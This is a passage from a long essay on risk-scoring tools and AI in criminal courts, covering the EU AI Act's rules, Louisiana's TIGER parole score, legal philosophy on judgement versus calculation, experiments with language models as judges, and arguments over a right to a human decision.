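The AI Act, which the European Union passed in 2024, regulates the tools as well as the people who use them. Since February 2025, article 5 has banned AI systems that assess the risk of a person committing a crime "based solely on" profiling or on an assessment of personality traits. The ban does not apply to systems that support a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective and verifiable facts linked to the crime. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists the banned practice as "Individual criminal offence risk assessment or prediction", which makes the ban look broader than it is.

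In article 5 of the AI Act, "solely" describes the basis of the risk assessment, whereas article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general data-protection law, concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. The prediction itself therefore has to rest on more than a profile, and a police force can't make a banned prediction lawful by having an officer make the final decision.

It is uncertain how much more the EU AI Act bans. EU law defines profiling broadly, as automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, including predictions of behaviour. By that definition, Defendant A's score of 5 in the invented county is entirely profiling. But the Act's preamble suggests a narrower ban, on predicting crime from characteristics such as nationality, place of residence, number of children, debts and type of car, without any reasonable suspicion based on facts. The Act also has separate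 rules for tools that assess the risk of reoffending "not solely" by profiling, so its drafters evidently expected some of these tools to be lawful. A score is more likely to be permitted if it draws on proven offences and feeds into a person's own assessment.

The Act classes the permitted tools as "high-risk", meaning it allows them but attaches duties to them. Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, includes tools that law-enforcement authorities use to assess the risk of reoffending. Those authorities include the bodies that carry out criminal penalties, so a prison tool like Catalonia's RisCanvi could qualify as high-risk. The list also covers systems that help a court research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case.

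Under the Act, a listed system is not high-risk if it does not materially influence decisions, for example because it performs only a preparatory task such as translating or indexing documents. This exception does not cover risk scores, however lightly the judge is supposed to weigh them, because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

Two of the duties concern the person who decides. Under article 14, developers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it), and disregard or reverse the output. The deploying body must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Green's evidence that people defer without noticing is a reason to doubt that overseers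 will use these powers.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that a deploying body takes "on the basis of" the output of most systems in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The decision need not be based solely on the output, so the right can apply even when a judge weighed the score with other evidence. Loomis received less than this, because he had only the judge's brief account of what his scores had contributed.

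The Act leaves countries considerable freedom to decide how much legal weight a score carries. Its preamble states that AI may support judges but should not replace them, though a preamble is not binding by itself. Article 14 does not prevent a country from attaching recommendations to scores, or probably even presumptions. A binding trigger, which requires the official to follow the score, is hard to reconcile with article 14 because it makes the official's power to disregard the output worthless. But article 14 is mainly a duty to design systems in a certain way, so a government could argue that it does not limit the legal effect national law gives to their output.

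Many of the tools courts use today might not count as AI systems under the Act. The Act's definition requires a system that infers how to produce its output, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude some long-established statistical methods. Since most risk scores come from classical statistics, a developer could argue that a fixed table of points falls outside the Act. A developer could not make that argument under Virginia's definition, so Virginia's law covers more of the tools in use, although its rule about human decisions is weaker than the Act's.

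The high-risk duties are also not yet in force. They were due to apply from August 2026, but Regulation 2026/1744, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. Parliament approved the change in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The duties were postponed partly because the technical standards meant to help developers comply were late. The Commission requested the standards in 2023, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025).

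Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU has merely given itself more time. She objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. Article 5 already bans the crudest predictions, but because of the delay, anyone whom a lawful tool scores before December 2027 will have to rely on data-protection law or national law for human oversight.

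### Louisiana's parole law

Louisiana's prisons use a tool called TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry). The state corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University built it to work out which prisoners most needed counselling, therapy or job training, using a $1.75 million federal grant. Keith Nordyke, one of its creators, told ProPublica that the purpose was "to slow down the revolving door". The parole board began to see the scores in 2018.

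At first a score affected only how many votes a prisoner needed. The statute in Justia's *2020 Louisiana Laws* (2020) normally required a unanimous panel for parole, but two votes out of three were enough if the prisoner met a list of conditions, including a low-risk rating. A prisoner with a moderate rating could still get parole by persuading all three members. Alonzo Allen did so in 2021, after a board member asked whether "this instrument might be wrong" and a warden praised his efforts. When ProPublica interviewed him, he had kept to the terms of his parole for almost four years.

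Since 1 August 2024, Louisiana's Act 11 has required every grant of parole to have a unanimous vote, a low-risk rating, a clean disciplinary record for three years and completed programmes, according to the Louisiana State Legislature's *Résumé Digest* (2024). Another law abolished parole for nearly everyone whose crime came after that date, so the low-risk requirement applies mainly to people whose crimes came earlier.

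Calvin Alexander had the same risk rating as Allen and a similar criminal history. He was 70, nearly blind and in a wheelchair, and had taken anger management classes and learned a trade. Two months before his hearing, prison officials wrote that his moderate rating made him ineligible for parole. TIGER relies mostly on facts such as age at first arrest, work history and earlier parole violations, and does not count what a prisoner has achieved in prison. About 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prisoners, had moderate or high ratings, though some were ineligible for parole regardless of their rating.

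Louisiana's rule is a binding trigger on the ladder, but it works in the opposite direction from Kentucky's, which can only lead to release. In Louisiana, a moderate or high score bars a prisoner from parole, while a prisoner with a low score gets only a hearing before people who may still refuse. Seven criminal justice experts told ProPublica that no other state uses scores to exclude large numbers of prisoners from parole automatically.

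The Louisiana State Legislature's current statute, *RS 15:574.2*, still contains the language of the older approach. It directs the board to consider "all pertinent information" about each prisoner, including conduct and attitude in prison, and a provision that predates TIGER describes a risk tool as available to the board "for consideration". None of this can now change the result for a prisoner with a moderate rating.

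Legislators decided that only low-risk prisoners could have parole, and the head of the corrections department approves the tool that determines who is low-risk. But they made these choices for thousands of prisoners at once, and nobody with the power to release Alexander had to consider his case. Legislators may set eligibility rules, and these are often blunt, like the rule that a prisoner must have a clean record for three years. That rule depends on something he did and could have avoided, whereas a TIGER rating depends on how other people with similar histories behaved. Officials could also change who passes by approving a different tool.

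State Senator Patrick McMath, the bill's sponsor, defended it as a way to clear a backlog. He argued that unrealistic applications were delaying the prisoners who most deserved release. ProPublica found that the number of cases the board heard fell by 40% between 2016 and 2023, which makes the backlog a poor justification.

### How much did the score change?

The board paroled 185 people in Governor Jeff Landry's first two years, against 858 in the two years before, according to a later analysis by ProPublica and Verite News. Most of this 78% fall came before the TIGER score rule took effect, so TIGER doesn't account for all of it. The Louisiana Board of Pardons & Committee on Parole's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) records 71 grants in 2024 and 114 in 2025. Even if all 71 had come in the seven months before the rule, that would be about ten a month, compared with about 36 a month in the two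 years before Landry.

The early drop is more likely due to the board's membership, since Landry has appointed five of its seven members. In 2025, even though the new law screened out anyone not rated low-risk, the board granted parole in only 29% of the cases it decided, down from about half before Landry. The board also points to the growing share of prisoners convicted of violent offences, but that share rose gradually, from about 43% in 2012 to over 55% in 2025, so it can't explain much of a collapse that happened in one year.

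The effect of the score itself is easier to see in cancelled hearings. The board cancelled at least 70 between August and mid-December 2024 because of prisoners' ratings. The total effect must be larger, because it includes people who never got a hearing date, but nobody has published a figure for how many of them the board would have released.

Many people the score excludes will still leave prison when their credit for good behaviour entitles them to release. The board now reviews risk information for this group to decide what supervision they need, which is close to what TIGER's creators designed it to do. Even so, *Louisiana's Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More* (Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara, 2026) reports a forecast by the Crime and Justice Institute that the rollback of parole will double the prison population by 2034. That forecast covers the abolition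 of parole as well as the score rule.

The most obvious legal objection is that the US Constitution forbids laws that increase the punishment for a crime after someone has committed it. Sonja Starr, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told ProPublica that the score rule appears to do this. In *Garner v. Jones* (2000), the US Supreme Court asked whether a change to Georgia's parole rules created a significant risk of longer imprisonment. The Court gave weight to the Georgia board's power to hold an earlier hearing if a prisoner's circumstances changed. Louisiana's board has no such power when a prisoner's score is moderate, which strengthens Starr's argument. The state could answer that release was always at the board's discretion, so no prisoner lost anything he was entitled to. The legislature amended the same section of the statute twice in 2025 and left the low-risk requirement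 in place.

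## Is legal judgement something that calculation cannot do?

Some people think humans should make legal decisions because judging is a different kind of task from calculating. This is largely right about risk scores, which estimate how likely something is, because most questions in a bail or sentencing case are not about likelihood. It is much harder to show that no computer could answer those questions.

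People who say that machines cannot judge may mean that no machine ever could, that none can yet, or that none should be allowed to. Better software could disprove the claim that no machine can judge yet, but it would not affect the claim that none should.

### Five arguments about judging and calculating

Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist who wrote one of the first chatbots, made the best-known argument that machines should not judge, however capable they become, in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He was answering John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, who had asked, "What do judges know that we cannot tell a computer?" and thought the answer was nothing. Weizenbaum found the question obscene. He argued that people understand one another because they have lived human lives, and that a computer's intelligence, however great, would always be alien to human concerns.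 He granted that computers could make judicial decisions and that some might be correct, but only "on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

Weizenbaum explains why a computer's grounds for a decision would be foreign to a defendant, but not why that should lead her to reject a correct decision. For that he needs a premise about what courts owe the people they judge, which is a moral matter rather than a fact about computers.

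The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made an argument about rules that does not depend on computers. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he pointed out that rules use general words, which have clear cases and doubtful ones. A rule against vehicles in a park plainly covers an ordinary car, but it may or may not cover a child's electric toy car. Hart called this open texture. Drafters cannot foresee every combination of facts, and they have not settled what they want in unforeseen cases, such as whether a quiet park matters more than the child's fun. In a doubtful case, the words do not fix the answer, so the judge has to choose one.

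If Hart is right, neither a human judge nor a machine can calculate the answer to a doubtful case from the rule alone. A machine could still choose an answer, perhaps by following what most people mean by "vehicle", and Hart's argument doesn't show that it would choose badly.

Ronald Dworkin, an American philosopher, thought Hart left judges too free. In *Law's Empire* (1986) he described law as interpretation, in which a judge looks for the principles that fit past decisions and best justify them morally. One of his examples is *Riggs v. Palmer*, an 1889 New York case in which a young man had poisoned his grandfather to inherit under the old man's will. The statute on wills contained no exception for murderers, but the court refused to let him inherit, on the principle that no one should profit from his own wrong. Dworkin thought this principle was already part of the law and that recognising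 it took moral judgement.

Dworkin's premises rule out any method of judging that ignores morality, which includes every risk score, but they don't rule out every machine. He believed that hard cases nearly always have a right answer, and he imagined a judge with superhuman powers, Hercules, who could find it. Someone who accepts all of this could consistently welcome a machine that reasoned well about morality. Dworkin's theory therefore supports, at most, the claim that machines cannot judge yet.

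In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Brian Cantwell Smith distinguished reckoning, the skilled processing of data, from judgement, which requires a commitment to the world that the data describe. A person with judgement cares whether her picture of a situation is true, notices when it no longer fits, and takes responsibility for acting on it. Smith thought that existing systems only reckon and that people should not use them for work that needs judgement, but he did not rule out a future machine that could judge.

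Smith wrote before today's language models, but their success would not show whether he was right, because he was describing a relation to the world rather than a level of performance. This makes his argument hard to refute, but it also limits its relevance to defendants. If two systems decided every case alike and only one of them cared about the truth, defendants would get the same results from either.

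Mireille Hildebrandt, a lawyer and philosopher, makes a narrower argument in *Law as Computation in the Era of Artificial Legal Intelligence* (2018). Law works through written language, whose meaning people can dispute. A lawyer can argue that courts have misread a word for years, and the judge has to answer the argument. Software trained on past judgments predicts what courts would do if they carried on as before. If a court treated that prediction as the law, lawyers could no longer challenge past practice. This is a reason not to let such software decide cases, but it leaves room for tools whose output lawyers can challenge.

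None of the five shows that a machine could never decide a case correctly. Hart and Dworkin are the most useful for assessing risk scores, because they describe work that any judge must do, and we can check how much of it a score does.

### Defendant A's bail hearing

Defendant A, from the invented county, has a score of 5, and police rearrested 35 of every 100 earlier defendants with that score. Suppose A is charged with breaking into a parked car. The county's law lets a judge detain anyone who poses "a serious danger to the public" that no condition of release would adequately reduce. The law exempts the main carer of a child unless the charge is violent. Defendant A looks after a nine-year-old brother while their mother works nights.

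The judge first has to decide what counts as a serious danger. The phrase might include another car break-in, or it might cover only violence. To decide, she reads the statute, earlier cases and any evidence of the law's purpose. This interpretation includes some evaluation, because calling a harm "serious" is a judgement about how much it matters.

She must decide what counts as danger before she can ask how likely it is, which is a prediction. If any new offence counts, 35 in 100 is a reasonable place to start. If only violence counts, the figure is probably far lower, because rearrests for violence are much rarer. A's score was not built to measure the risk of violence. It also does not estimate what A would do under a curfew or with text reminders about hearings, although the law makes the effect of such conditions decisive.

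How much risk justifies detention is an evaluative question. If a judge detains everyone whose chance of offending is *p*, then for each person who would have offended, the number she holds who would not have is

$$\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

At 35%, that is about 1.9 people. At 3%, a typical rate of rearrest for a violent felony, it is about 32. The arithmetic makes the choice clearer, but it can't determine whether 32 is too many or whether the answer should change if the crime is a killing.

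Finally, the judge must decide whether the exemption applies. She has to establish from testimony whether A really looks after the boy. The mother is at home during the day, so the judge must also interpret "main carer", a phrase as open-textured as "vehicle".

| Question | Kind | What A's score contributes |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a serious danger? | Interpretive, partly evaluative | Nothing |
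| How likely is it if A goes home? | Predictive | 35 in 100, but for any rearrest |
| How much risk justifies detention? | Evaluative | Nothing |
| Is A the main carer of a child? | Factual and interpretive | Nothing |

The legislature could turn the whole case into a calculation. It could define danger as any rearrest, set the threshold at 35% and repeal the exemption. A clerk could then decide A's case from the points table. Louisiana did something close to this with parole. Legislators would still have to make the interpretive and evaluative choices, but they would make them once for everybody, without knowing about A's brother.

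### How a score can change the question

A score might also change what the judge thinks she is deciding. The philosopher Dasha Pruss argues this about sentencing tools in *Mechanical Jurisprudence and Domain Distortion* (2021). Her term "domain distortion" means that a method brings values into how people reason about the field where they use it.

Pruss argues that these tools presuppose legal formalism, the view that judges decide cases by applying rules to facts and need no values of their own. A tool can process only recorded information and predict only outcomes that someone has counted, so a court that organises sentencing around its output has to treat a sentence as something that follows from facts about the offender. Pruss adds that the tools blur the difference between establishing guilt and choosing a punishment. Whether Eric Loomis drove the car in La Crosse was a question of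 fact. How long he should spend in prison depends partly on what punishment is for, but a score can make that look like another question of fact.

This differs from automation bias. A judge could examine A's score sceptically, correct a mistaken 5 to a 4, and still spend the hearing on whether A will be rearrested, when the legal question is whether A poses a serious danger.

There is a good reply for bail, where judges had to consider danger long before they had scores. A judge who works from intuition may never notice that she has a threshold, whereas a defence lawyer can challenge a printed one such as "high risk at 5". Developers could also reduce the mismatch by predicting violence separately, as the PSA does. The reply is weaker for sentencing, where risk is only one consideration. Blame and deterrence have no score, so a report that scores only risk can make it seem more important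 than the law intends. How often this happens is an empirical question that Pruss's conceptual argument cannot settle.

### The case for formulas

The strongest evidence against leaving everything to human judgement concerns prediction. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared experts with simple formulas at predicting outcomes such as success in training or on parole. The formulas did as well or better in nearly all of them. Grove, Zald and colleagues combined 136 studies in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000) and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Unlike people, a formula gives the same fact the same weight every time.

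Meehl knew that an expert sometimes has information that a formula lacks. He imagined an accurate formula that predicts a man will go to the cinema on Friday, when the man has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula. The danger is that experts make such exceptions too often, which makes their predictions worse overall. A judge who releases A because A "seems sincere" may be making this mistake.

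Meehl's findings would be a strong reason to use the formula if A's hearing were only about the chance of rearrest. But they cover only that row of the table, because a study can compare experts with formulas only when someone can later check who was right, and nobody can check later whether a 35% risk was too low to justify detention.

In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein extend the criticism to the other rows by examining unwanted variation between people who judge the same case. They discuss an older study in which 208 American federal judges read the same 16 hypothetical cases. The judges were unanimous about imposing a prison sentence in only three. The average sentence was seven years, and two judges picked at random would typically differ by almost four years.

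Such differences are hard to defend as the exercise of judgement. If one judge would hold A and the judge next door would not, on identical facts, A's freedom depends on which judge is scheduled to hear the case. The authors mainly recommend structuring human judgement, for example by having people assess parts of a problem separately before reaching an overall view, though they also favour rules and algorithms in many settings.

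However, a consistent decision can still be wrong. A rule that detained every defendant would have no noise. Variation is also unwanted only if the cases are alike, and two defendants with the same points may differ in ways that ought to matter, such as who depends on them at home.

### Judges' shortcuts

Judges may also weigh fewer things than the idea of judgement suggests. In a 2001 study of bail in Britain, Mandeep Dhami and Peter Ayton found that a short series of questions, asked in a fixed order, could reproduce magistrates' decisions. Dhami's later observations in two London courts (2003) suggest what the questions were. In one court, the best simple model checked whether the prosecution had opposed unconditional bail, then whether an earlier court had imposed conditions or custody, and then whether the police had. It predicted a restrictive decision if any answer was yes. All three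 questions are about what other officials had requested or decided, and none is about how dangerous the defendant is.

A rule that is meant to predict well can be just as short. In *Simple Rules to Guide Expert Classifications* (2020), Jung, Concannon and colleagues built scoring rules that people can apply in their heads, including one for bail that uses only age and past missed hearings. They estimated that such rules could reduce detention without increasing missed hearings. So the London shortcut was weak because it relied on facts that were of little use to the court in checking the other officials' work, not because it was short.

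The most detailed study, *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026), examined 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. After each hearing, the magistrate either granted a personal bond, which lets the defendant go home without paying first, or set money bail. The researchers looked for decision trees that would reproduce each magistrate's choices. A decision tree is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions, in this case about the defendant's record and charge.

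On the full set of cases, the best decision tree matched at least 85% of decisions for only four of the 21 magistrates. The researchers then removed about 18% of all cases because none of the relevant magistrate's well-fitting trees could predict them. On the remaining cases, a tree no more than five questions deep matched at least 85% of decisions for 17 magistrates. Removing the cases that a type of model gets wrong makes that type of model look better on the rest.

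Manchanda and colleagues defend the removal by saying that the missing cases were noise. They read the paperwork for 100 of them and found mistakes on forms, records from other counties, and details of the case that the database did not contain. It is fair to exclude a form with two incompatible boxes ticked, but the missing details can explain a judge's decision. The database recorded the same class of family assault for two men. The one who had slammed a car door on a woman's ankle received a personal bond, while the one who had repeatedly punched his wife and hit their three-month-old child did not. The magistrate said the difference was the severity of the violence. Because the study tests whether judges follow formulas, details like these look more like evidence than noise.

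Even the decisions that fit a tree were not necessarily calculations, because someone who thinks carefully about each case can still be predictable. Some of the most useful variables were also legal categories, such as a new offence while on pretrial release, so a tree that includes them may partly describe magistrates applying the law. The study supports the narrower conclusion that a few recorded facts predict much of the routine work in a busy bail court.

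The study is also evidence against the view that human judgement treats people as equals. Each magistrate seemed to follow a different formula. In matched pairs of similar cases, two different magistrates reached the same result only about 55% of the time, whereas most magistrates agreed with their own earlier decisions 60 to 80% of the time. Two of them, labelled Judge 4 and Judge 9, disagreed in 94% of cases where the defendant was 24 or younger. For A, who is 21, the result could depend on which of them was on duty. For 12 of the 21 magistrates, whether the defendant was African American was among the 15 most important variables, which does not prove discrimination but is a reason to investigate. Manchanda and colleagues argue that courts could use such formulas to find and reduce inconsistency, but do not propose replacing the magistrates.

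### Language models as judges

A points table cannot read a statute, but language models, which learn from large amounts of text and write text in reply, can at least attempt the interpretive and evaluative questions in A's case. Researchers have tested this by giving models the same files that human judges received in earlier experiments.

The first of these studies, *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026), gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal in a war crimes case that 31 American federal judges had already decided in an experiment. The defendant was a general convicted of aiding crimes against civilians. In some versions he regretted the violence and worked for reconciliation, and in others he ridiculed the tribunal. The precedent supported the conviction in half the versions and reversal in the rest. A formalist would follow the precedent and ignore the general's character, whereas legal realists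 would expect character to matter because they think judges respond to more than legal rules.

As realists would predict, the human judges were more likely to uphold the conviction of the unrepentant general, and precedent had no reliable effect on them. GPT-4o's decisions followed precedent and not the general's character, much as law students' decisions had in the same experiment. When precedent supported conviction and the general was sympathetic, the model upheld the conviction every time, while about 40% of the judges did. It still did so when the researchers told it to adopt a realist philosophy, but it gave realist-sounding reasons.

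Because GPT-4o had limited memory, it worked from summaries of the longest documents, which may have lost some of the subtle cues about character. About half of the newer models that could read the full file did respond to sympathy, though usually less than to precedent. The evidence that models follow precedent is therefore stronger than the evidence that character does not affect them.

In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) then repeated an experiment with a more ordinary dispute. A passenger had been badly injured in a car accident, and 61 federal judges had to choose which state's law governed her damages. Nebraska law gave her $750,000 for pain and similar harms, while Kansas law capped the award at $250,000. Some judges applied a Wyoming rule that picks the state where the accident happened. Others applied a South Dakota standard that picks the state with the "most significant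 relationship" to the case, which the experiment's designers took to mean the state where both parties lived.

GPT-5 gave the designers' answer in all 200 runs, while the judges did so 52% of the time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, but two older models scored 50%. One of those, GPT-4.1, always applied the South Dakota standard instead of the Wyoming rule, apparently because it defaulted to the parties' home state whatever the law required.

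For the Wyoming files, this is good evidence that recent models follow a clear rule more reliably than judges do. When the rule required the cap and the injured woman was the more sympathetic party, only about a third of a small group of judges applied it. Some judges may have misread the facts, and others may have thought the cap unjust. Because the rule was clear, differing readings of an open-textured phrase cannot explain the result.

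The South Dakota files are harder to mark because the standard lists several connections to consider, including where the injury happened. One judge chose Kansas because the accident, the rental car and the medical treatment were all there. Posner and Saran doubt that such a decision is an error. If they are right, GPT-5's perfect score on these files shows that it consistently chose the mainstream reading, but doesn't show that this reading was the only lawful one. Hart would have expected this problem with marking wherever the law doesn't give a single answer.

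Other experiments test open texture more directly. Engel and McAdams (2024), as described in *Judge AI*, asked GPT which objects count as vehicles under a rule against vehicles in the park, and its answers matched people's reasonably well. *The Silicon Reasonable Person* (2025) compares models with people in more than 10,000 simulated judgments about standards such as negligence. Some models, like the human participants, gave more weight to social cues than to economic efficiency, although legal textbooks suggest the reverse. So open texture alone does not put a question beyond a computer. When a legal question depends on how ordinary people use a word, a model that imitates ordinary usage well can provide useful evidence. That evidence is less useful when the judge has to decide whether the ordinary usage should prevail, as in the case of the murdering heir.

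The models have done worse in that kind of case. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with lay people and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The human participants balanced legal rules against justice in the particular case. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the law when told to do justice, whereas Dworkin's judge has to do both at once. These models are well behind the current ones, so the results are not evidence of a permanent limit. They do suggest that a person who writes the instructions can settle the hardest part of a case before the model is given the file.

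The choice of model can also determine the recommendation. Rizner and Krzus (2025), in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, asked different models whether to break a contract when paying compensation would be cheaper than performing it. One recommended breach in 3.9% of cases and another in 100%. The models resemble the magistrates in Harris County, who were each fairly consistent but differed from one another. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* suggests that a court using a single model would remove the variation between judges, since the models' sentences varied much less than those of 123 retired judges. But every defendant would then face the same philosophy of law, chosen by the official who bought the software.

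Models can also be too easily swayed by advocacy. Researchers in Ireland found that the quality of the legal arguments influenced every major model they tested, according to Scottish Legal News' *Study: AI judges risk being too persuadable*. Good arguments should influence judges, so this is a fault only when a weak case wins because a better lawyer presented it.

Eric Posner, who led the two replications, doubts that models will replace judges. In a lecture reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he objected that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision. The same is true of people. The general's character influenced the judges in the war crimes experiment, but none mentioned it in their written reasons. Of cases that could go either way, Posner said, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it", which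 does not depend on any difference in ability between models and judges.

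## Is a person entitled to be judged by a person?

If Defendant A's county bought a tool that predicted rearrest better than any of its judges, many people would still want a judge to decide whether A goes home. Stern (2024), in *Commentary on John Tasioulas*, reports a strong belief in most jurisdictions that AI should not replace judicial decisions, at least for now. Accuracy can't justify that belief if the tool makes fewer mistakes, so defenders of human judges usually argue that only a person can treat A as an individual, give reasons A can dispute, answer for the decision or show mercy.

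### Judging the decision instead of the decider

Two American law professors doubt that people have such a right. One of them, Huq (2020), argues in *A Right to a Human Decision* that people are already involved in every tool, because they choose its data, the outcome it predicts and its threshold. A right worth having must therefore mean that a person reviews the case after the tool has classified someone. Huq finds no general justification for this and instead proposes a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision". Besides producing scores that match real rates of rearrest, the tool must not rely on flawed data and must meet ordinary industry standards.

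Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, proposes a contest in which a program and, say, ten average judges write opinions in the same ten cases, and a panel of experts grades them without knowing which are the machine's. If the program persuades the panel at least as well as the average judge does, Volokh thinks it should be allowed to decide cases. His rule is to consider "the output, not the method". Panels can be wrong, and an opinion may persuade them because it leaves out something they don't know. Volokh replies that the people who choose human judges are fallible too.

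Neither argument supports letting a points table decide A's case. Volokh expects a machine judge to publish written opinions, and a total of 5 is not a written opinion. Huq thinks machines are unsuitable for decisions with a moral component, and deciding how much risk justifies detention has one. For today's risk scores, their disagreement with defenders of human judgement is therefore mostly about whether a judge should be free to depart from a forecast better than her own.

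### The record of people like A

One objection to the forecast is that it judges A by what other people did. Philosophers have studied a similar complaint in accident cases. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) describes a bus that causes harm. In one version, a witness who is right about 70% of the time identifies it as a Blue Bus Company bus. In the other, nobody saw the bus, but the company runs 70% of the buses in the area. Courts accept the witness and usually reject the market share, although the probability is the same. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), a Massachusetts court refused to hold a bus company liable even though it had the only franchise for a bus line on the street where a bus had harmed Mrs Smith. Ross notes that psychologists have found the same reluctance among lay people.

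Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, explained the difference by causation. The bus caused the witness's report but not the company's market share, so a correct verdict based on the share would be a matter of luck. Enoch and colleagues instead ask whether the evidence is sensitive, meaning that it would probably have been different if the claim had been false. If the bus had belonged to a rival, the witness would probably have said so, but Blue Bus would still have run 70% of the buses.

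They don't think courts should value sensitivity for its own sake. In *Sensitivity, safety, and the law* (Enoch and Spectre, 2019), two of them repeat their doubts about letting theories of knowledge determine legal policy. They care about deterrence. Suppose there are 100 such accidents with no witnesses, and Blue Bus drivers cause 70 of them. If market share were enough to prove liability, the company would pay for all 100 and its rivals would pay for none of the 30 they caused. The rivals would have no financial reason to drive carefully, and Blue Bus would keep paying for accidents it could not prevent.

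Huq accepts this argument for findings about the past but not for predictions. No witness has seen what A will do next month, so the judge has no sensitive evidence to prefer. This seems right, and it removes much of the objection to scores in bail hearings. The objection still applies to scores that agencies use to detect benefit fraud, because whether a claimant lied is a question about the past. If an agency stopped an honest claimant's payments because 70% of similar claimants had lied, she would be in the same position as Blue Bus. A score could still be a reason to check her claim.

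The point about incentives also applies to some predictions. Louisiana's TIGER rating doesn't account for what a prisoner achieves in prison, so someone with a moderate rating can't earn a parole hearing by changing.

Judges also generalise. Volokh observes that we distrust testimony from a litigant's close friend because experience suggests that such witnesses are biased. A judge who thinks that young defendants with missed hearings are unreliable is using a rough version of A's points table, without the figures. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, describes individual justice as assessing each case on its own merits, without generalising from earlier ones, and argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve it. No judge could follow that description literally, because without generalising she would not know whether a missed hearing was a bad sign.

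A weaker version is more plausible. Whoever decides should be able to notice a fact that the generalisation leaves out. A judge might learn that A missed the hearing because A's little brother was in hospital, and the points table has no row for that. The developer could add a row for it, but couldn't add one for everything that might happen to a person.

Huq replies, much as Meehl did, that people make too many exceptions. He cites studies in which probation officers made a tool's predictions less accurate by overriding them. He also points to the federal sentencing guidelines, which the US Supreme Court made advisory in 2005. Differences between judges then grew sharply, doubling by one estimate. This evidence is a good argument against giving judges a general power to disagree with the forecast, but a weaker one against letting them depart from it because of a specific fact they can verify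 and state.

### Reasons that A can dispute

Alonzo Allen won parole in Louisiana after a board member asked whether his moderate risk rating might be wrong. That required someone willing to hear an argument, and Allen needed something he could argue with.

Tasioulas (2024), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, sets out what a proper explanation would require if a machine replaced the judge. An explanation must exist and not be secret, and ordinary people must be able to follow it. It must justify the decision as well as describe how it came about, and that justification must be what actually produced the decision. He gives the example of a program that classified animals in pictures as wolves or huskies by detecting snow. Its answers were mostly correct, but snow in a picture does not justify classifying the animal as either one.

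A's points table does better than most software on these tests because it is public, simple, and actually used to produce the score. But it can justify only the prediction, not the decision to jail someone over a 35% risk.

Huq points out that officials often act without giving reasons. Legislatures pass statutes without justifying them, and the US Supreme Court refuses most appeals without explanation. He adds that there are reasons for a machine's decision, which people settled when they designed the machine. This is true of A's table, but the designers' reasons concern everyone under 23 and can't show that a particular entry in A's file is correct.

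A hearing is most clearly valuable when the file contains mistakes. Huq discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. A conscientious official investigated and found the mistake. Huq warns against basing a right on her case, because people with bad claims will appeal too. Officials may not be able to tell them from people like Taylor, and those who appeal may be richer or better informed. He therefore prefers to improve the data for everyone, and he rejects even a limited right of appeal for people who, like A, are only just over the threshold.

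That argument is serious for appeals that ask an official to make a new prediction, but much weaker for an error like Taylor's, which documents can often prove and an official can correct without a prediction. Better data will also come too late for someone who needs a home this month. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, in addition to the checks on whole systems that Huq favours. The two are compatible, and the developer could use successful challenges to identify which records to fix.

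It is less clear that the reasons must come from a human. Volokh would ask a machine judge for reasons that support its decision, even if those reasons did not lead to the decision, since people often can't tell why they reached a judgement either. Tasioulas calls such reasons "fool's gold", but human judges give them too, as in the war crimes experiment. A defendant can still appeal against an insincere reason if somebody has to test it against the law and can change the result. The argument from reasons supports a right to dispute a decision more strongly than a right to a decision made by a human.

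### A judge who lives under the same law

Tasioulas thinks that even a machine that gave excellent reasons for a decision could not answer for them. A judge commits herself to the law and to the decision as a correct application of it, and the person she sentences can hold her to that. He thinks this has value even to people who lose, and that this is why some want a court to hear their case when they have little chance of winning. Volokh disagrees because he regards a judge's oath and sense of responsibility as means to fair and sound results, so a machine that produced better results without them would be enough.

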